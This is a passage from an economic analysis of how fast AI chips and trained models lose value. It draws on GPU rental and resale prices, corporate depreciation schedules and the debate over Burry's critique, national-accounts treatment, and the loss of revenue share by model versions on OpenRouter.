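| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 |

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the price of a typical one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 to $2.35, while the composite barely changed. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that providers often leave their on-demand prices unchanged for months, so a shortage first appears as a lack of free capacity. Most customers rent for six months or longer, at negotiated prices that rarely become public.

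Other sources extend the record to late 2026. Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025) and Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) quote an index from the data firm Silicon Data, and the reference guide *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index* gives a later value. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares advertised prices with transaction prices at neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in AI chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that dozens of providers post.

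| Date | Measure | H100 | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Silicon Data index | $3.06 | – |
| June 2025 | Silicon Data index | $2.36 | – |
| December 2025 | Silicon Data index | $2.10 | $1.35 |
| May 2026 | Silicon Data index | $2.64 | – |
| October 2026 | Neocloud transactions | $2.74 | – |
| October 2026 | Advertised, median | $3.53 | – |
| November 2026 | Posted on-demand, median | $3.92 | $1.94 |

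Prices in different rows are hard to compare because advertised prices can be well above what customers pay. A single measure can also be misleading for a few weeks. In May 2026 a rival index jumped to about $3.20 and then fell back to $2.63, while Silicon Data's rose slowly to almost the same level. None of these series goes back to May 2020, when the H100's predecessor, the A100, was released, so they cannot show how the A100's rental price changed from launch.

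Still, H100 rents clearly fell until late 2025 and then rose, even though the chips were getting older and Nvidia was already selling better ones. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from AI agents and open models, and to memory prices that had risen four- to fivefold in a year. The memory prices made new servers more expensive, and some operators delayed or abandoned their purchases. An old chip gains value when its replacement costs more or arrives late. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier.

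A few months earlier, Princeton CITP had argued that H100 and A100 rents had collapsed to running costs plus a small margin. The rents it quotes do not support this. At $2.10 an hour, an H100 rented out 60% of the time earns about $11,000 a year, compared with $3,000 for the higher of the two running costs used earlier. Even an A100 at $1.35 earns about $7,100. Princeton CITP's other worry is harder to dismiss. The companies with the power and buildings to use second-hand chips are largely the same ones that would be selling them, so there might be few buyers if they all upgraded at once.

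### Did rents fall from $8 to below $1?

Brightman's case for a three-year economic life depends on falling rents. Brightman writes that the H100's rental price fell from peaks near $8 an hour in 2024 to below $3 in late 2025 and below $1 in early 2026. A fall from $8 to $1 in two years would be a loss of 65% a year.

The two ends of that range come from different markets. The most expensive sellers charged around $8 during the shortage. In the first quarter of 2024, SemiAnalysis' composite was $5.78, and customers who signed for a year paid about $2.80. Crosley dates the $8 peak to late 2024, but the Silicon Data index he cites was $3.06 that September.

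The figure below $1 comes from the open spot market, as Brightman acknowledges in an endnote. Spot customers pay less because the provider can interrupt them. The same endnote puts index rates at $2 to $3 in December 2025, and neither of the main indexes was close to $1 the following spring. Even spot prices seem to have been generally above $1 in late 2026. Sarı finds that they are typically 46% below on-demand prices for the group of chips that includes the H100. Applying that discount to the November median gives about $2.10.

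Brightman's result depends heavily on the rent he assumes. He assumes that customers rent each chip for 60% of the year, or 5,256 hours, so an extra 84 cents an hour would cancel the $4,400 loss he estimates for the fourth year. If that loss assumes a rent of about $1 an hour, the chip breaks even at about $1.84. An H100 bought in 2023 reached its fourth year in 2026, when index rents were well above that. By his test, such a chip has an economic life of more than three years, though a fall in demand could still shorten the lives of chips bought later.

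### From rents to a yearly rate

SemiAnalysis' composite rental price for the H100 fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, which gives a simple estimate of how fast the chip lost earning power. The midpoints of the two periods are about 2.46 years apart.

- The share of the rent that remained was 2.80 ÷ 6.62 = 0.423.
- The share that remained after each year was 0.423^(1 ÷ 2.46) = 0.705.
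- The yearly loss was therefore 1 − 0.705, or about 30%.

Rents come only from working chips. If another 5% of chips break each year and earn nothing, the average loss rises to 33%.

The result is almost the same as the 30% in *GATE*, but only by coincidence, since *GATE* based its rate on hardware failures. The result also depends heavily on which prices are compared.

| H100 rent | Start | End | Yearly change |
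|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | $6.62, second half of 2023 | $2.80, March 2026 | −30% |
| Composite | $4.44, third quarter of 2024 | $2.80, March 2026 | −25% |
| Composite | $2.79, July 2025 | $2.80, March 2026 | about 0% |
| One-year contract | $2.98, second half of 2023 | $1.70, October 2025 | −24% |
| One-year contract | $2.98, second half of 2023 | $2.35, March 2026 | −9% |
| One-year contract | $2.35, second quarter of 2024 | $2.35, March 2026 | 0% |

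(The contract prices are the midpoints of SemiAnalysis' ranges.)

Measuring depreciation from the H100's launch gives a high rate because too few H100s were available in 2023 and buyers bid up the price. The premium disappeared as supply caught up. This fall in price looks like depreciation in the data, but the chips had not aged much and new models had not yet made them obsolete.

One-year contract prices had less room to fall because they already included part of the expected decline. A customer who expects rents to drop will not agree to pay today's rent for a whole year. Contract prices are therefore a better guide to what an owner can earn, but not to the chip's value, which also depends on how many more years of rent a buyer expects.

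### What used chips sell for

Second-hand prices should include those expectations. For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a working cluster from used V100s, the generation before the A100, and collected prices from eBay. A V100 with 16 gigabytes of memory cost $10,000 at release in May 2018 and $60 in March 2026, a loss of 48% a year. An A100 with 40 gigabytes fell from $12,000 to $1,900, or 27% a year.

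Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) describes a much healthier market. Barkr values assets for lenders that accept them as collateral, so it has a commercial interest in that market. Its index of resale prices rose from 100 in July 2024 to 118.2 in March 2026, the highest level on record.

| Used chip, spring 2026 | Cao and colleagues | Barkr |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | $60 | – |
| A100 | $1,900 (40 GB), $5,800 (probably 80 GB) | $10,000–15,000 |
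| H100 | $18,500 | $25,000–30,000 |

A new H100 had a list price of about $32,000 in 2024. Based on Cao and colleagues' used price, it had since lost roughly a quarter of its value a year, compared with about 8% a year based on the middle of Barkr's price range. The National Law Review mentions reports of even lower resale prices, with H100 systems selling for less than half the price of new ones.

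Part of the gap may come from differences in what buyers get. Data centres usually buy whole servers, and Barkr finds that servers with eight chips sell about four times as fast as single cards. Cao and colleagues could replace their 128-chip cluster for about $22,000, but only $7,680 of that is for the chips. The rest pays for second-hand processors, memory, network cards and other parts, which don't necessarily lose value at the same rate. Barkr also values an H100 in a data centre with a secure power supply more highly than the same chip in a warehouse, because the buyer can start using an installed chip at once.

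The two sources also disagree about when the loss occurs. According to Barkr, chips lose 30–40% of their list price in the first year and then roughly hold their value for two to four years. Cao and colleagues fit this curve to their data:

price = launch price × e^(−(t ÷ τ)^β)

Here t is the chip's age in months, and τ and β set how soon and how sharply the price falls. For the V100, τ is 48.3 and β is 2.43, so the price falls only 3% in the first year and much more later. But apart from the launch price, all the data come from chips at least three years old, so the curve is weak evidence about the early years. It also fits poorly in the middle, giving about $715 for May 2024, when Cao and colleagues paid $215 for V100s.

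Early data are lacking because a few large companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and the chips they keep have no resale price. Cao and colleagues could find no bulk prices for models that the largest cloud companies were still using. Owners tend to sell the chips that are worth least to them, so used prices may understate the value of those they keep. US export controls also lower resale prices by excluding Chinese buyers, without changing what a chip can do.

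Very old chips seem to have lost value rapidly even during the recent boom. V100 prices fell by about half each year between May 2024 and March 2026, while Barkr's index was rising. According to Sarı, the median posted rent for chips from before 2020 also fell, from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and November 2026, while the median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60.

### The method economists used on personal computers

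Economists have a better method than following one model's price. Dunn, Doms and colleagues (2004), in *How Fast Do Personal Computers Depreciate?*, collected 12,896 prices of used desktops from dealers' price guides for 1985 to 2002. They then estimated how much of each price came from the computer's features, how much from the date and how much from the age of the model:

log of price = value of features + effect of date + effect of age

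The date effect measures how much cheaper a computer of a given quality became as better models came out. The age effect measures how much less an older model cost than a newer one with the same features on the same date. Together they give the loss over a year:

1 − total loss = (1 − loss from age) × (1 − fall in the price of computing)

Dunn and colleagues found that computers lost 22% of their value each year from aging, while the price of computing fell 33% a year. Together, these reduced a computer's value by 48% a year, and it was almost worthless after five years.

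Like Hulten and Wykoff, Dunn and colleagues had to correct for retired machines, which no longer appear in price guides. Little was known about when owners retired computers, so they assumed an average retirement age of five years. *Time Variation in Rates of Depreciation and Price Change for Personal Computers* (Byrne, Dunn and Pinto, 2016) reports that the yearly loss from age would have been only about 9% without this correction. More than half of the age effect therefore came from an assumption about retirements.

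It was also uncertain how much of the loss in value came from age and how much from the falling price of computing. When Dunn and colleagues used the official price index for computers, which fell by 21.5% a year, the loss from age rose to 35%. The total loss stayed between about 47% and 52% in every version they tried. Geske and colleagues attributed almost none of the loss to age itself because they counted outdated features separately.

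Used prices can also be too low if sellers mainly get rid of faulty machines and buyers suspect it. Dunn and colleagues tested for this by checking the prices that dealers, who know how to judge a computer, had paid for machines in excellent condition. These prices fell with age in the same way, which gave no sign of the problem. The problem may be worse for AI chips, since buyers cannot easily tell how hard or how hot a chip has run. Cao and colleagues stress-tested their used chips before installing them and kept 10% extra as spares.

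Byrne and colleagues extended the data to 2014 in a preliminary paper. Without correcting for retirements, they found that desktops lost about 13% of their value a year from age, both before and after 2003. But the fall in the price of computing slowed from 39% a year to 14%, so the total loss fell from 47% a year to 25%. Desktops held their value better because new ones were improving more slowly, not because they had become more durable. A depreciation rate measured while AI chips are improving rapidly could also fall if progress slows.

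#### Has anyone repeated it for AI chips?

No published study appears to have repeated the full method for AI chips. Zhang and colleagues apply a related method to AI models rather than hardware. Barkr's index comes closest, because it also uses a regression, with a separate constant for each chip model. The constants stop the index from rising just because more expensive chips enter the market. But the index cannot separate the effect of a chip model's age from the effect of the date, because the H100 gets a year older with each calendar year. When the index rises by 18%, older chips may still have lost value compared with new ones while all computing became more expensive.

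Dunn and colleagues could separate the two because many models of different ages had similar features. There are far fewer AI chips to compare, and successive generations differ in speed, memory and connections all at once, so estimates would depend heavily on which features were included. In Byrne and colleagues' data, adding a direct measure of processor performance lowered the estimated age-related loss from 19% to 10% a year.

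The personal-computer formula can still show how much the 30% fall in the H100's rent depends on the general price of computing:

| Assumed yearly fall in the price of computing | Remaining loss from age |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 15% | 17% |
| 24% (the long-run trend used earlier) | 7% |

If computing became 24% cheaper each year, age explains only 7 percentage points. But prices may not have followed that trend in these years. The H100's rent on one-year contracts fell by only 9% a year over the same period. If the trend had held, the formula would imply that chips gained about 20% a year from getting older. More plausibly, shortages kept the price of computing above its trend.

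Comparing different chips on the same date avoids distortion from shortages that affect all of them equally. Sarı's median rents for November 2026, from the newest generation to the oldest, are $7.99 for a B200, $3.92 for an H100, $1.94 for an A100 and $0.99 for a V100. Each chip rents for about half as much as the one a generation newer. From the H100 to the V100, which is about five years older, the rent falls by roughly 24% per year of age.

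This comparison is close to Hulten and Wykoff's definition of economic depreciation, but uses rents instead of purchase prices. It supports a depreciation rate somewhat below 30% for a chip's rental income. But it mixes the effects of age and design, since a V100 is both older and less capable. According to Nvidia results reported by Barkr, the B200 trains AI models about 2 to 2.2 times as fast as the H100. Its rent is also about twice as high, so customers pay roughly the same for each unit of training on either chip. Most of the difference in rent therefore reflects the B200's better design rather than wear on the H100.

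### When clouds stop offering a chip

Retirements are more direct evidence of lost capacity. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, retired its original machines with Nvidia's K80, P100 and P40 chips in August and September 2023, according to an account quoted in Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation*. Nvidia had launched these chips between 2014 and 2016. Azure retired its V100 machines in September 2025, about seven and a half years after launching them.

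| Chip | Azure retirement | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| K80, P100 and P40 | August and September 2023 | 7–9 years |
| V100 | September 2025 | about 7.5 years |

Barkr also gives seven and a half years for the V100 but dates the launch of Azure's machines to 2016 and 2017, which would make the figure at least eight years. Seven and a half years fits a launch in early 2018.

These dates show how long Azure offered a type of machine, which is longer than the average chip was in use. Microsoft presumably bought some V100s after 2018, and it may have removed many before the service ended. Cao and colleagues write that data centres typically replace chips after about three years, when warranties expire. The Azure dates are consistent with this if some owners replace their chips early, or if a provider keeps only part of its fleet until the service ends.

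A chip that leaves a large data centre may also keep working elsewhere. The V100 was still available to rent in November 2026, more than a year after Azure dropped it. Sarı lists the K80 among the chips that small providers still offer, 12 years after its launch. These listings don't include the number of customers who rent the chips. About a week of continuous rental at the posted $0.99 an hour would cover the cost of a V100 and its share of a second-hand cluster, so demand at that price is probably small.

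Cao and colleagues' cluster is the most direct evidence that a chip's price may be a poor guide to its capacity. They ran the cluster for a year. Its chips were of a type that had lost more than 99% of its original price, yet it could serve a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). On a smaller model, used V100s produced 18 times as many tokens per second per dollar of purchase price as used H100s. This advantage shrinks once the owner has to pay for power, because older chips need much more electricity per token. Cao and colleagues conclude that running them makes economic sense only where electricity is cheap.

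When the stock of chips is measured by the calculations it can perform, the V100's long service matters more than its $60 price. If chips run for eight years, retirements and breakdowns together remove well under 30% of the stock a year, even when purchases have stopped growing.

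## Useful lives in company accounts and official statistics

In late 2026, most companies that own AI chips spread the cost of their servers over five or six years. Some critics think three years would be more accurate.

### What a useful life does to profit

*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives the example of a company that buys $1 billion of servers. The company charges $167 million a year if it depreciates them over six years, and $333 million a year if it depreciates them over three. Suppose the servers work for six years and bring in $400 million a year after running costs.

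| Useful life in the accounts | Yearly profit, years 1–3 | Yearly profit, years 4–6 | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $67 million | $400 million | $1.4 billion |
| Six years | $233 million | $233 million | $1.4 billion |

A longer useful life doesn't change total depreciation or cash flow, since the company paid for the servers at the start. In *Tech Giants Extending Server Depreciation Period*, Zhu therefore advises investors to compare profit with operating cash flow.

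If a company spends the same amount on servers every year, its yearly charge eventually equals its yearly spending, whatever life it chooses. The choice has a lasting effect on profit only while spending grows. With spending growing at a continuous rate g and a useful life of T years, the charge as a share of current spending is

(1 − e^(−gT)) ÷ (gT)

| Yearly growth of spending | Charge with a three-year life | Charge with a six-year life |
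|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 87% | 76% |
| 30% | 69% | 50% |
| 84% | 46% | 27% |

The last row uses the growth in capital spending that the four largest companies reported for the third quarter of 2026. At that growth rate, a three-year life would raise the depreciation charge by about 70%. The dispute about useful lives therefore matters most during a boom, when few of the chips have been in use long enough to show how long they last.

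### The lives companies use

Early in the decade, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of servers over three or four years, according to theCUBE Research. All three then moved to six years. The table below combines the useful lives that Sean collected from annual reports with the companies' statements about their main changes since 2022.

| Company | Server life in late 2026 | Main changes since 2022 | Effect the company gave |
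|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, five for some equipment | Four to five in 2022, five to six in 2024, some back to five in 2025 | $3.6 billion less depreciation in 2022, $1.4 billion more in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | Four to six in July 2022 | $3.7 billion more operating profit in the following year (forecast) |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | Four to six in 2023 | $3.9 billion less depreciation in 2023 |
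| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most equipment to 5.5 in 2025 | $2.9 billion less depreciation in 2025 |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Five to six in 2023 | $20 million lower expenses in 2023 |

Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, reports that Oracle has also extended the useful lives it assigns to its computing hardware, and describes five or six years as the common range among the large cloud companies.

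None of the companies in the table reports a separate useful life for AI chips. They group the chips with other servers and networking equipment, so the averages include machines that have little to do with AI. Microsoft (2026) gives a range wide enough to include almost all the useful lives under discussion.

Amazon has cited technical progress as a reason both to lengthen and to shorten the useful lives of its equipment. When it lengthened them in 2022, it credited "continuous improvements in our hardware, software, and data center designs", as quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. When it shortened the life of some equipment in 2025, Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attributed the change to the faster pace of technology development, especially in AI. An estimate of useful life has to allow for both design improvements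 that help a company keep a machine running longer and better new machines that give it a reason to retire the old one sooner.

The shorter life reduced Amazon's net income by $1.0 billion in 2025. Amazon had also decided to retire some equipment early. Cooper puts the resulting charges at about $920 million, and Deep Quarry reports that Amazon expected the early retirements to reduce operating income by another $0.6 billion in 2025.

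Meta lengthened the useful lives of its equipment on 1 January 2025, the same day Amazon shortened its own, and this raised Meta's net income by $2.59 billion. That figure covers only equipment already in service at the end of 2024, according to a filing quoted by Hudson Labs, so it excludes everything Meta bought during 2025. The two decisions may be consistent, because Amazon rents computing to customers who can switch to newer chips elsewhere, while Meta uses its chips for its own services and can give older ones easier work.

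#### Longer-lived buildings and lower capital spending

In July 2026 Microsoft extended the useful life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years, citing its operating history and the expected use of the buildings (CFO Dive, 2026). The new estimate also lowered its expected capital spending for 2026 from $190 billion to $175 billion, although Fortune (2026) points out that the size of the investment did not change.

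The reason is how Microsoft treats leases. It counts finance leases, which resemble purchases, as capital spending, but not operating leases, which resemble ordinary rent. Companies usually treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers at least 75% of the building's remaining life. If a building's estimated life rises from 15 to 25 years, a 15-year lease covers only 60% of it and would usually become an operating lease. So even gross investment depends partly on estimated lives. Comparisons of Microsoft's capital spending before and after July 2026 will understate its growth.

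### Burry's $176 billion

The best-known critic of these estimates is Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*. In November 2025 he claimed that the large cloud companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". According to the National Law Review, he assumed that chips have an economic life of two to three years, not the four to six years that the companies use in their accounts.

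The size of Burry's estimate is plausible if the short life is right. A company that buys servers evenly through 2026 will have charged 83% of their cost as depreciation by the end of 2028 if it uses a three-year life, but only 42% if it uses a six-year life. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about $740 billion in 2026. If 65% of that goes to servers and networking, as at Alphabet, the difference on that year's purchases is about $200 billion. Older servers, which a three-year schedule would already have written off, would reduce the total, and purchases in 2027 and 2028 would increase it. Spending has grown so much since Burry made his estimate that his assumption now implies a larger figure.

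The weak part of Burry's argument is his assumption that the chips last two to three years. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate them over four to six years, based on how long and how heavily they have seen the chips work. Nvidia has an obvious interest in the answer, and Burry disputes those customers' accounts. But the retirement dates of Microsoft's cloud machines, seven years or more after launch, support the view that some chips stay useful well beyond three years.

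Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued at the DealBook Summit in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer, according to *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026). Better software can keep an old chip useful to its owner, but it does less to support the chip's price, because it usually runs on new chips too and lowers the cost of computing for everyone.

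The word "fraud" is also too strong, because a company can misjudge the useful life of its chips without intending to mislead anyone. The National Law Review notes that US rules treat a change in useful life as a change in an estimate, which the company has to support with evidence and its auditors can check.

TheCUBE Research expects a smaller correction, with Nvidia's faster release cycle shortening useful lives from six years to five. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* (2025) cites a warning in The Economist that lives of one to two years could take $2 trillion to $4 trillion off the market value of the big technology companies. No retirement record described so far suggests lives that short for most chips.

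### Are the rules at fault?

Cooper, who writes for the accounting site The Footnotes Analyst, is not persuaded that the useful lives are unreasonable. Under US and international accounting rules, an asset's useful life is the period for which a particular company expects to use it, so two companies with different plans can correctly choose different lives for the same chip.

A company that plans to sell its chips early should also subtract the expected sale price, or residual value, from the cost it spreads. In the earlier example, a $30,000 chip that was still working was worth $13,100 after three years. A company that sells it then should charge (30,000 − 13,100) ÷ 3, or about $5,600 a year. That is only 13% more than the $5,000 a year charged by a company that keeps the chip for six years and expects nothing at the end. Burry's shorter life would therefore have a much smaller effect on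 profit if chips sold for that much after three years.

Cooper also argues that companies have reason to be realistic, because assuming too long a useful life leads to higher charges or a visible loss later, as it did at Amazon. This discipline works slowly during a boom. If a company's spending grows 84% a year, only 16% of everything it has bought is more than three years old, so a mistake about how hardware fares in its fourth year would hardly show in the accounts yet.

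Cooper thinks that early depreciation of AI infrastructure may be too low because US rules do not require companies to depreciate each significant part of an asset over its own life. International rules do require this practice, which is called componentisation. For example, an aircraft's airframe can have a different life from its other parts.

An installation might have $60 million of chips that last four years and $40 million of other equipment that lasts ten. Depreciating the two parts separately gives a charge of $19 million a year for the first four years (60 ÷ 4 + 40 ÷ 10). Depreciating everything over the cost-weighted average life of 6.4 years gives $15.6 million a year, which is 18% less, even though the estimated life of each part is the same.

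When companies change an estimate, they also leave past charges alone, so the change affects only later charges. If a company spreads the $1 billion cost of its servers over six years and discovers after three that they will last only four in all, it has charged $500 million so far and has to charge the other $500 million in the fourth year, three times the usual amount. If it instead starts with a four-year life and extends it to six after two years, it has $500 million left to spread over four years. Its annual charge falls from $250 million to $125 million, which is less than the $167 million it would have charged with a six-year life from the start. So in the first few years after a company lengthens its useful lives, its depreciation falls by more than it will in the long run.

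These examples support Cooper's view that honest estimates can still produce misleading depreciation charges. But the examples don't show that the estimates are right, and better rules would still require an estimate of the chips' useful life.

### Rebuilding Meta's fleet

To find out how much an outsider can learn, Rajgopal reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data and put his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals have. It also did not rent computing power to other companies, so its figures are easier to interpret.

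Rajgopal separates three questions that the public debate often combines: whether a company depreciates its chips too slowly and so overstates its profits, whether it must spend more than its depreciation charge to keep its place in the market, and whether it earns less on its chips than investors could earn elsewhere. Showing that an old chip still works does not settle any of them. He wants Meta to publish a table of its hardware fleet that investors can audit.

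People disagree partly because they mean different things by a chip's value. Rajgopal distinguishes four measures, and the prices given earlier show how much they can differ. The table applies them to an H100 a company bought for $32,000 in mid-2024.

| Measure | What it means | Value in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Historical cost | Purchase price minus depreciation so far, with a six-year life | $22,700 |
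| Exit value | What a buyer would pay for the used chip | $18,500 to $30,000 |
| Replacement value | The cost of the same computing on new hardware | about $11,300 |
| Value in use | What the chip will earn for its present owner | known at best to the owner |

(The replacement value uses the GB300's performance per dollar at 2025 prices. The chip may not deliver the same advantage on every task.)

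With a three-year life and no residual value, the chip would have a book value of $13,300, which is close to the cost of buying the same computing power again but below even the lowest estimate of the chip's resale price. The six-year book value is within the range of resale prices, so the companies' longer lives fit the market for used chips better than Burry's short life does. Used prices were high partly because new chips were scarce, and the six-year value could be too high after the shortage ends.

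The six-year schedule also did not overvalue an A100 at the end of its life. A 40-gigabyte card bought for $12,000 in May 2020 would have had a book value of about $330 in March 2026, when used ones sold for $1,900. The used price may have been below book value earlier.

Outsiders can observe prices like these, but not the value in use of Meta's chips. Rajgopal points out that chips earn money jointly with software, data and engineers, so even Meta may find it hard to assign income to one chip. Companies do not disclose replacement values either. Their accounts also do not show how much a company must spend to maintain its position. Warren Buffett counted this spending as a cost in his 1986 letter to shareholders, but accepted that people could only estimate it.

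### From an accounting life to δ

The useful life a company assigns to its servers is only indirect evidence of the depreciation rate δ in a growth model that counts calculations. That useful life ends when the company expects to stop using a server, even if another owner then runs the server for years. It also covers chips and other equipment together.

Companies start to depreciate an asset only when they put it into service. The National Law Review reported in December 2025 that the large cloud companies had more than $100 billion of assets under construction that they were not yet depreciating. A chip that waits a year for a building with power does no calculations and loses market value, but its book value stays the same.

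Accounting lives are still useful as rough forecasts of when companies will retire their servers. If companies switch off servers at the end of those lives, spending is constant and hardware improves at its usual pace, then by the retirement formula used earlier, retirement removes 7% of computing power a year with a six-year life, 9% with a five-year life and 21% with a three-year life. These figures exclude breakdowns.

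Amazon's cut in useful life from six years to five would add only about two or three percentage points to δ. A life of three years, Burry's upper figure, would add much more, but δ would still be below 30% unless breakdowns were unusually frequent. If purchases of computing stopped growing, 17% of the stock would be retired each year even with a six-year life.

The useful lives in company accounts are compatible with a 30% yearly fall in value, but they suggest that companies expect to keep using most of their hardware for longer than a 30% yearly loss of capacity would allow. The companies know how often their own hardware fails, but they also report higher profits if they assume longer lives.

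### Depreciation in the national accounts

BEA applies its own depreciation rates to past investment, rather than taking depreciation from company accounts, when it calculates the US capital stock and net domestic product. For example, when Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for its servers, the change reduced its reported profit but did not by itself change the official estimate of how much value the country's servers lost.

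Official depreciation rates for computing equipment and custom software range from 27% to 33% a year. The rates for computers are similar to the one in *GATE*, but they came from second-hand prices rather than counts of failed chips.

The evidence is old, and none of it covers modern AI servers. The mainframe rates go back to studies of IBM machines, and even the extended price data for personal computers end in 2014. The rate for custom software is based even less on observed prices, because it combines an assumed five-year life with a factor from work on physical assets.

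Applying an old depreciation rate to new hardware can greatly distort the measured stock. If statisticians apply 30% a year to a stock they have already adjusted for quality, a server counts for only 17% of its original capacity after five years. If the server still runs at full speed, its actual capacity is six times the measured amount.

#### No separate line for AI

The national accounts have no separate asset category for AI. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) explains that statisticians record it as part of software, computing equipment and data. Readers of the accounts therefore cannot see how large the stock of AI hardware is or apply a different depreciation rate to it. This matters because the amounts are large. Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide AI chip revenue at about $180 billion in 2025.

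Cloud computing also hides how much AI hardware industries outside technology use. When a bank buys its own servers, the accounts record an investment by the bank. When it rents the same servers from Amazon, they record an investment by Amazon and a current expense for the bank. This doesn't seriously distort estimates of the total hardware stock, since the servers still count once, but it makes AI capital seem concentrated in a few technology companies.

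The 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts treats dedicated cloud hardware as the customer's investment if the customer has a long contract for it and bears the operating risk. Most AI services do not meet these conditions, because customers pay for what they use and do not take on that risk. Cloud companies also move work between sites, so it can be hard to identify even the country where a calculation takes place.

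Bontadini and colleagues propose treating such payments as rent on a "shadow" stock of capital. If a company pays M a year for AI services and the yearly user cost of AI capital is r per dollar, the stock it uses is

K = M ÷ r

The depreciation rate enters through r, which has the same three parts as the user cost described earlier: a required return, δ and the price decline. The draft prints the formula with the price decline subtracted, but its own derivation requires adding it. With the earlier values of 7%, 5% and 24%, adding the decline correctly gives 36%. Subtracting it would give −12%, which would mean that owners pay customers to use their chips.

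Suppose a bank spends $10 million a year on AI services. A user cost of 36% implies that it uses about $28 million of capital. With a δ of 30%, like the official rate for mainframes, the user cost rises to 61% and the estimated capital falls to $16 million. The choice of δ therefore affects the estimated amount of capital as well as how fast it depreciates. Both capital estimates are probably too high, because a cloud bill also covers electricity, staff and the provider's profit.

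The price decline also needs better measurement. Bontadini and colleagues have built a trial price index for AI services that adjusts for quality and counts improvements from every source, including chips, data and model design. This suits their question of how quickly AI will spread through the economy. But treating the full decline as a loss on hardware would overstate how quickly chips lose value, because some of the gains come from software that also runs on old chips.

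Their framework also counts trained models as AI capital. Under existing rules, a company's spending on training its own model can in principle count as investment in software or research. If statisticians classed a model with custom software, they would assume a five-year life and a 33% depreciation rate, neither of which is based on evidence about AI models.

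## Trained models as a second stock that loses value faster

Developers use part of the compute stock to serve customers and part to train new models. A trained model is itself capital, because it keeps producing output after its training ends. Few developers disclose how they divide their computing, but Korinek and McKelvey (2026) assume in *Measuring the AI Economy* that about half goes to training and research. On that assumption, about $110 billion of US computing went into what they call "model capital" in 2025. They do not estimate how fast this capital depreciates.

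Zhang and colleagues analyze sales records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from almost every major developer. They find that the most capable models lose about 96% of their share of revenue within a year, even though they still work as well as they did at release.

### Following models from launch

The weekly records run from February 2024 to October 2026 and include 358 model versions from 41 developers. A version is one set of trained weights that a developer sells under its own name. Because the weights never change, any loss of value must come from obsolescence.

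Zhang and colleagues calculated each version's weekly share of all paid revenue on the marketplace, multiplying the tokens sold by their price to get the version's revenue. They compared later shares with the share in the fourth week because customers need a few weeks to adopt a new version. They could follow 176 versions for at least 26 weeks from launch. Of these, 62 were frontier versions, meaning they ranked among the most capable 10% on sale at launch.

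| Weeks since the fourth week | Share of revenue the median frontier version keeps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 12 | 50% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 52 | about 4% |

The central estimate is a continuous rate of decline of 3.2 a year, which leaves e^(−3.2), or 4%, of the original value after one year. Other ways of measuring the decline give yearly losses of 91 to 97%. The method closest to Hulten and Wykoff's definition of depreciation compares versions of different ages on the same date. It gives yearly losses of 86 to 94%, but covers only versions that are still on sale.

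How quickly a frontier version loses share depends on the type of work. It loses half its share of programming work in nine weeks and half its share of role-play in about seven months, but its share of translation doesn't fall during the first year. Programming makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies, so it dominates the average rate.

Developers rarely change a version's price after launch. Customers leave because newer versions offer more for the same money. At a given level of capability and speed, prices fall by 71% a year, almost entirely through new releases.

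### Where the lost share goes

To find out who gains the customers, Zhang and colleagues used versions at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices as a fixed point of comparison. They assumed that the appeal of these versions stays constant, so any fall in the versions' combined share measures how much more attractive the alternatives have become.

For the 28 frontier model versions still on sale after a year, newer versions from rival developers took 84% of the lost share, and newer versions from the same developer took 14%. If customers prefer to stay with the same developer, the 14% rises to about a third, but rivals still account for most of the loss.

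This split is less certain than the speed of the decline. With a comparison group at least a year old, the rivals' part drops to 53%. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, 2025) also found that new versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet took customers mainly from older Sonnets. When customers move to the same developer's next model, the developer loses much less than the fall in the old version's share suggests.

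A simple formula predicts the decline:

yearly rate of loss = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here g is the yearly improvement in the best available models, s is the version's market share, and θ measures how strongly customers respond to capability. With their estimates of 1.03 for g, 1.6% for s and 2.74 for θ, the predicted rate is 2.78 a year. The versions actually lost share to other products at a rate of 2.56 a year. If models stopped improving, g would be zero and old versions would keep their customers.

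### A small share of a much larger market

Revenue on OpenRouter grew about 12.5-fold during a typical frontier version's first year, so a version could lose most of its market share and still earn almost as much as before. The next table shows this for a version that starts with 10% of a market worth $100 million a month.

| | Market | Version's share | Version's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
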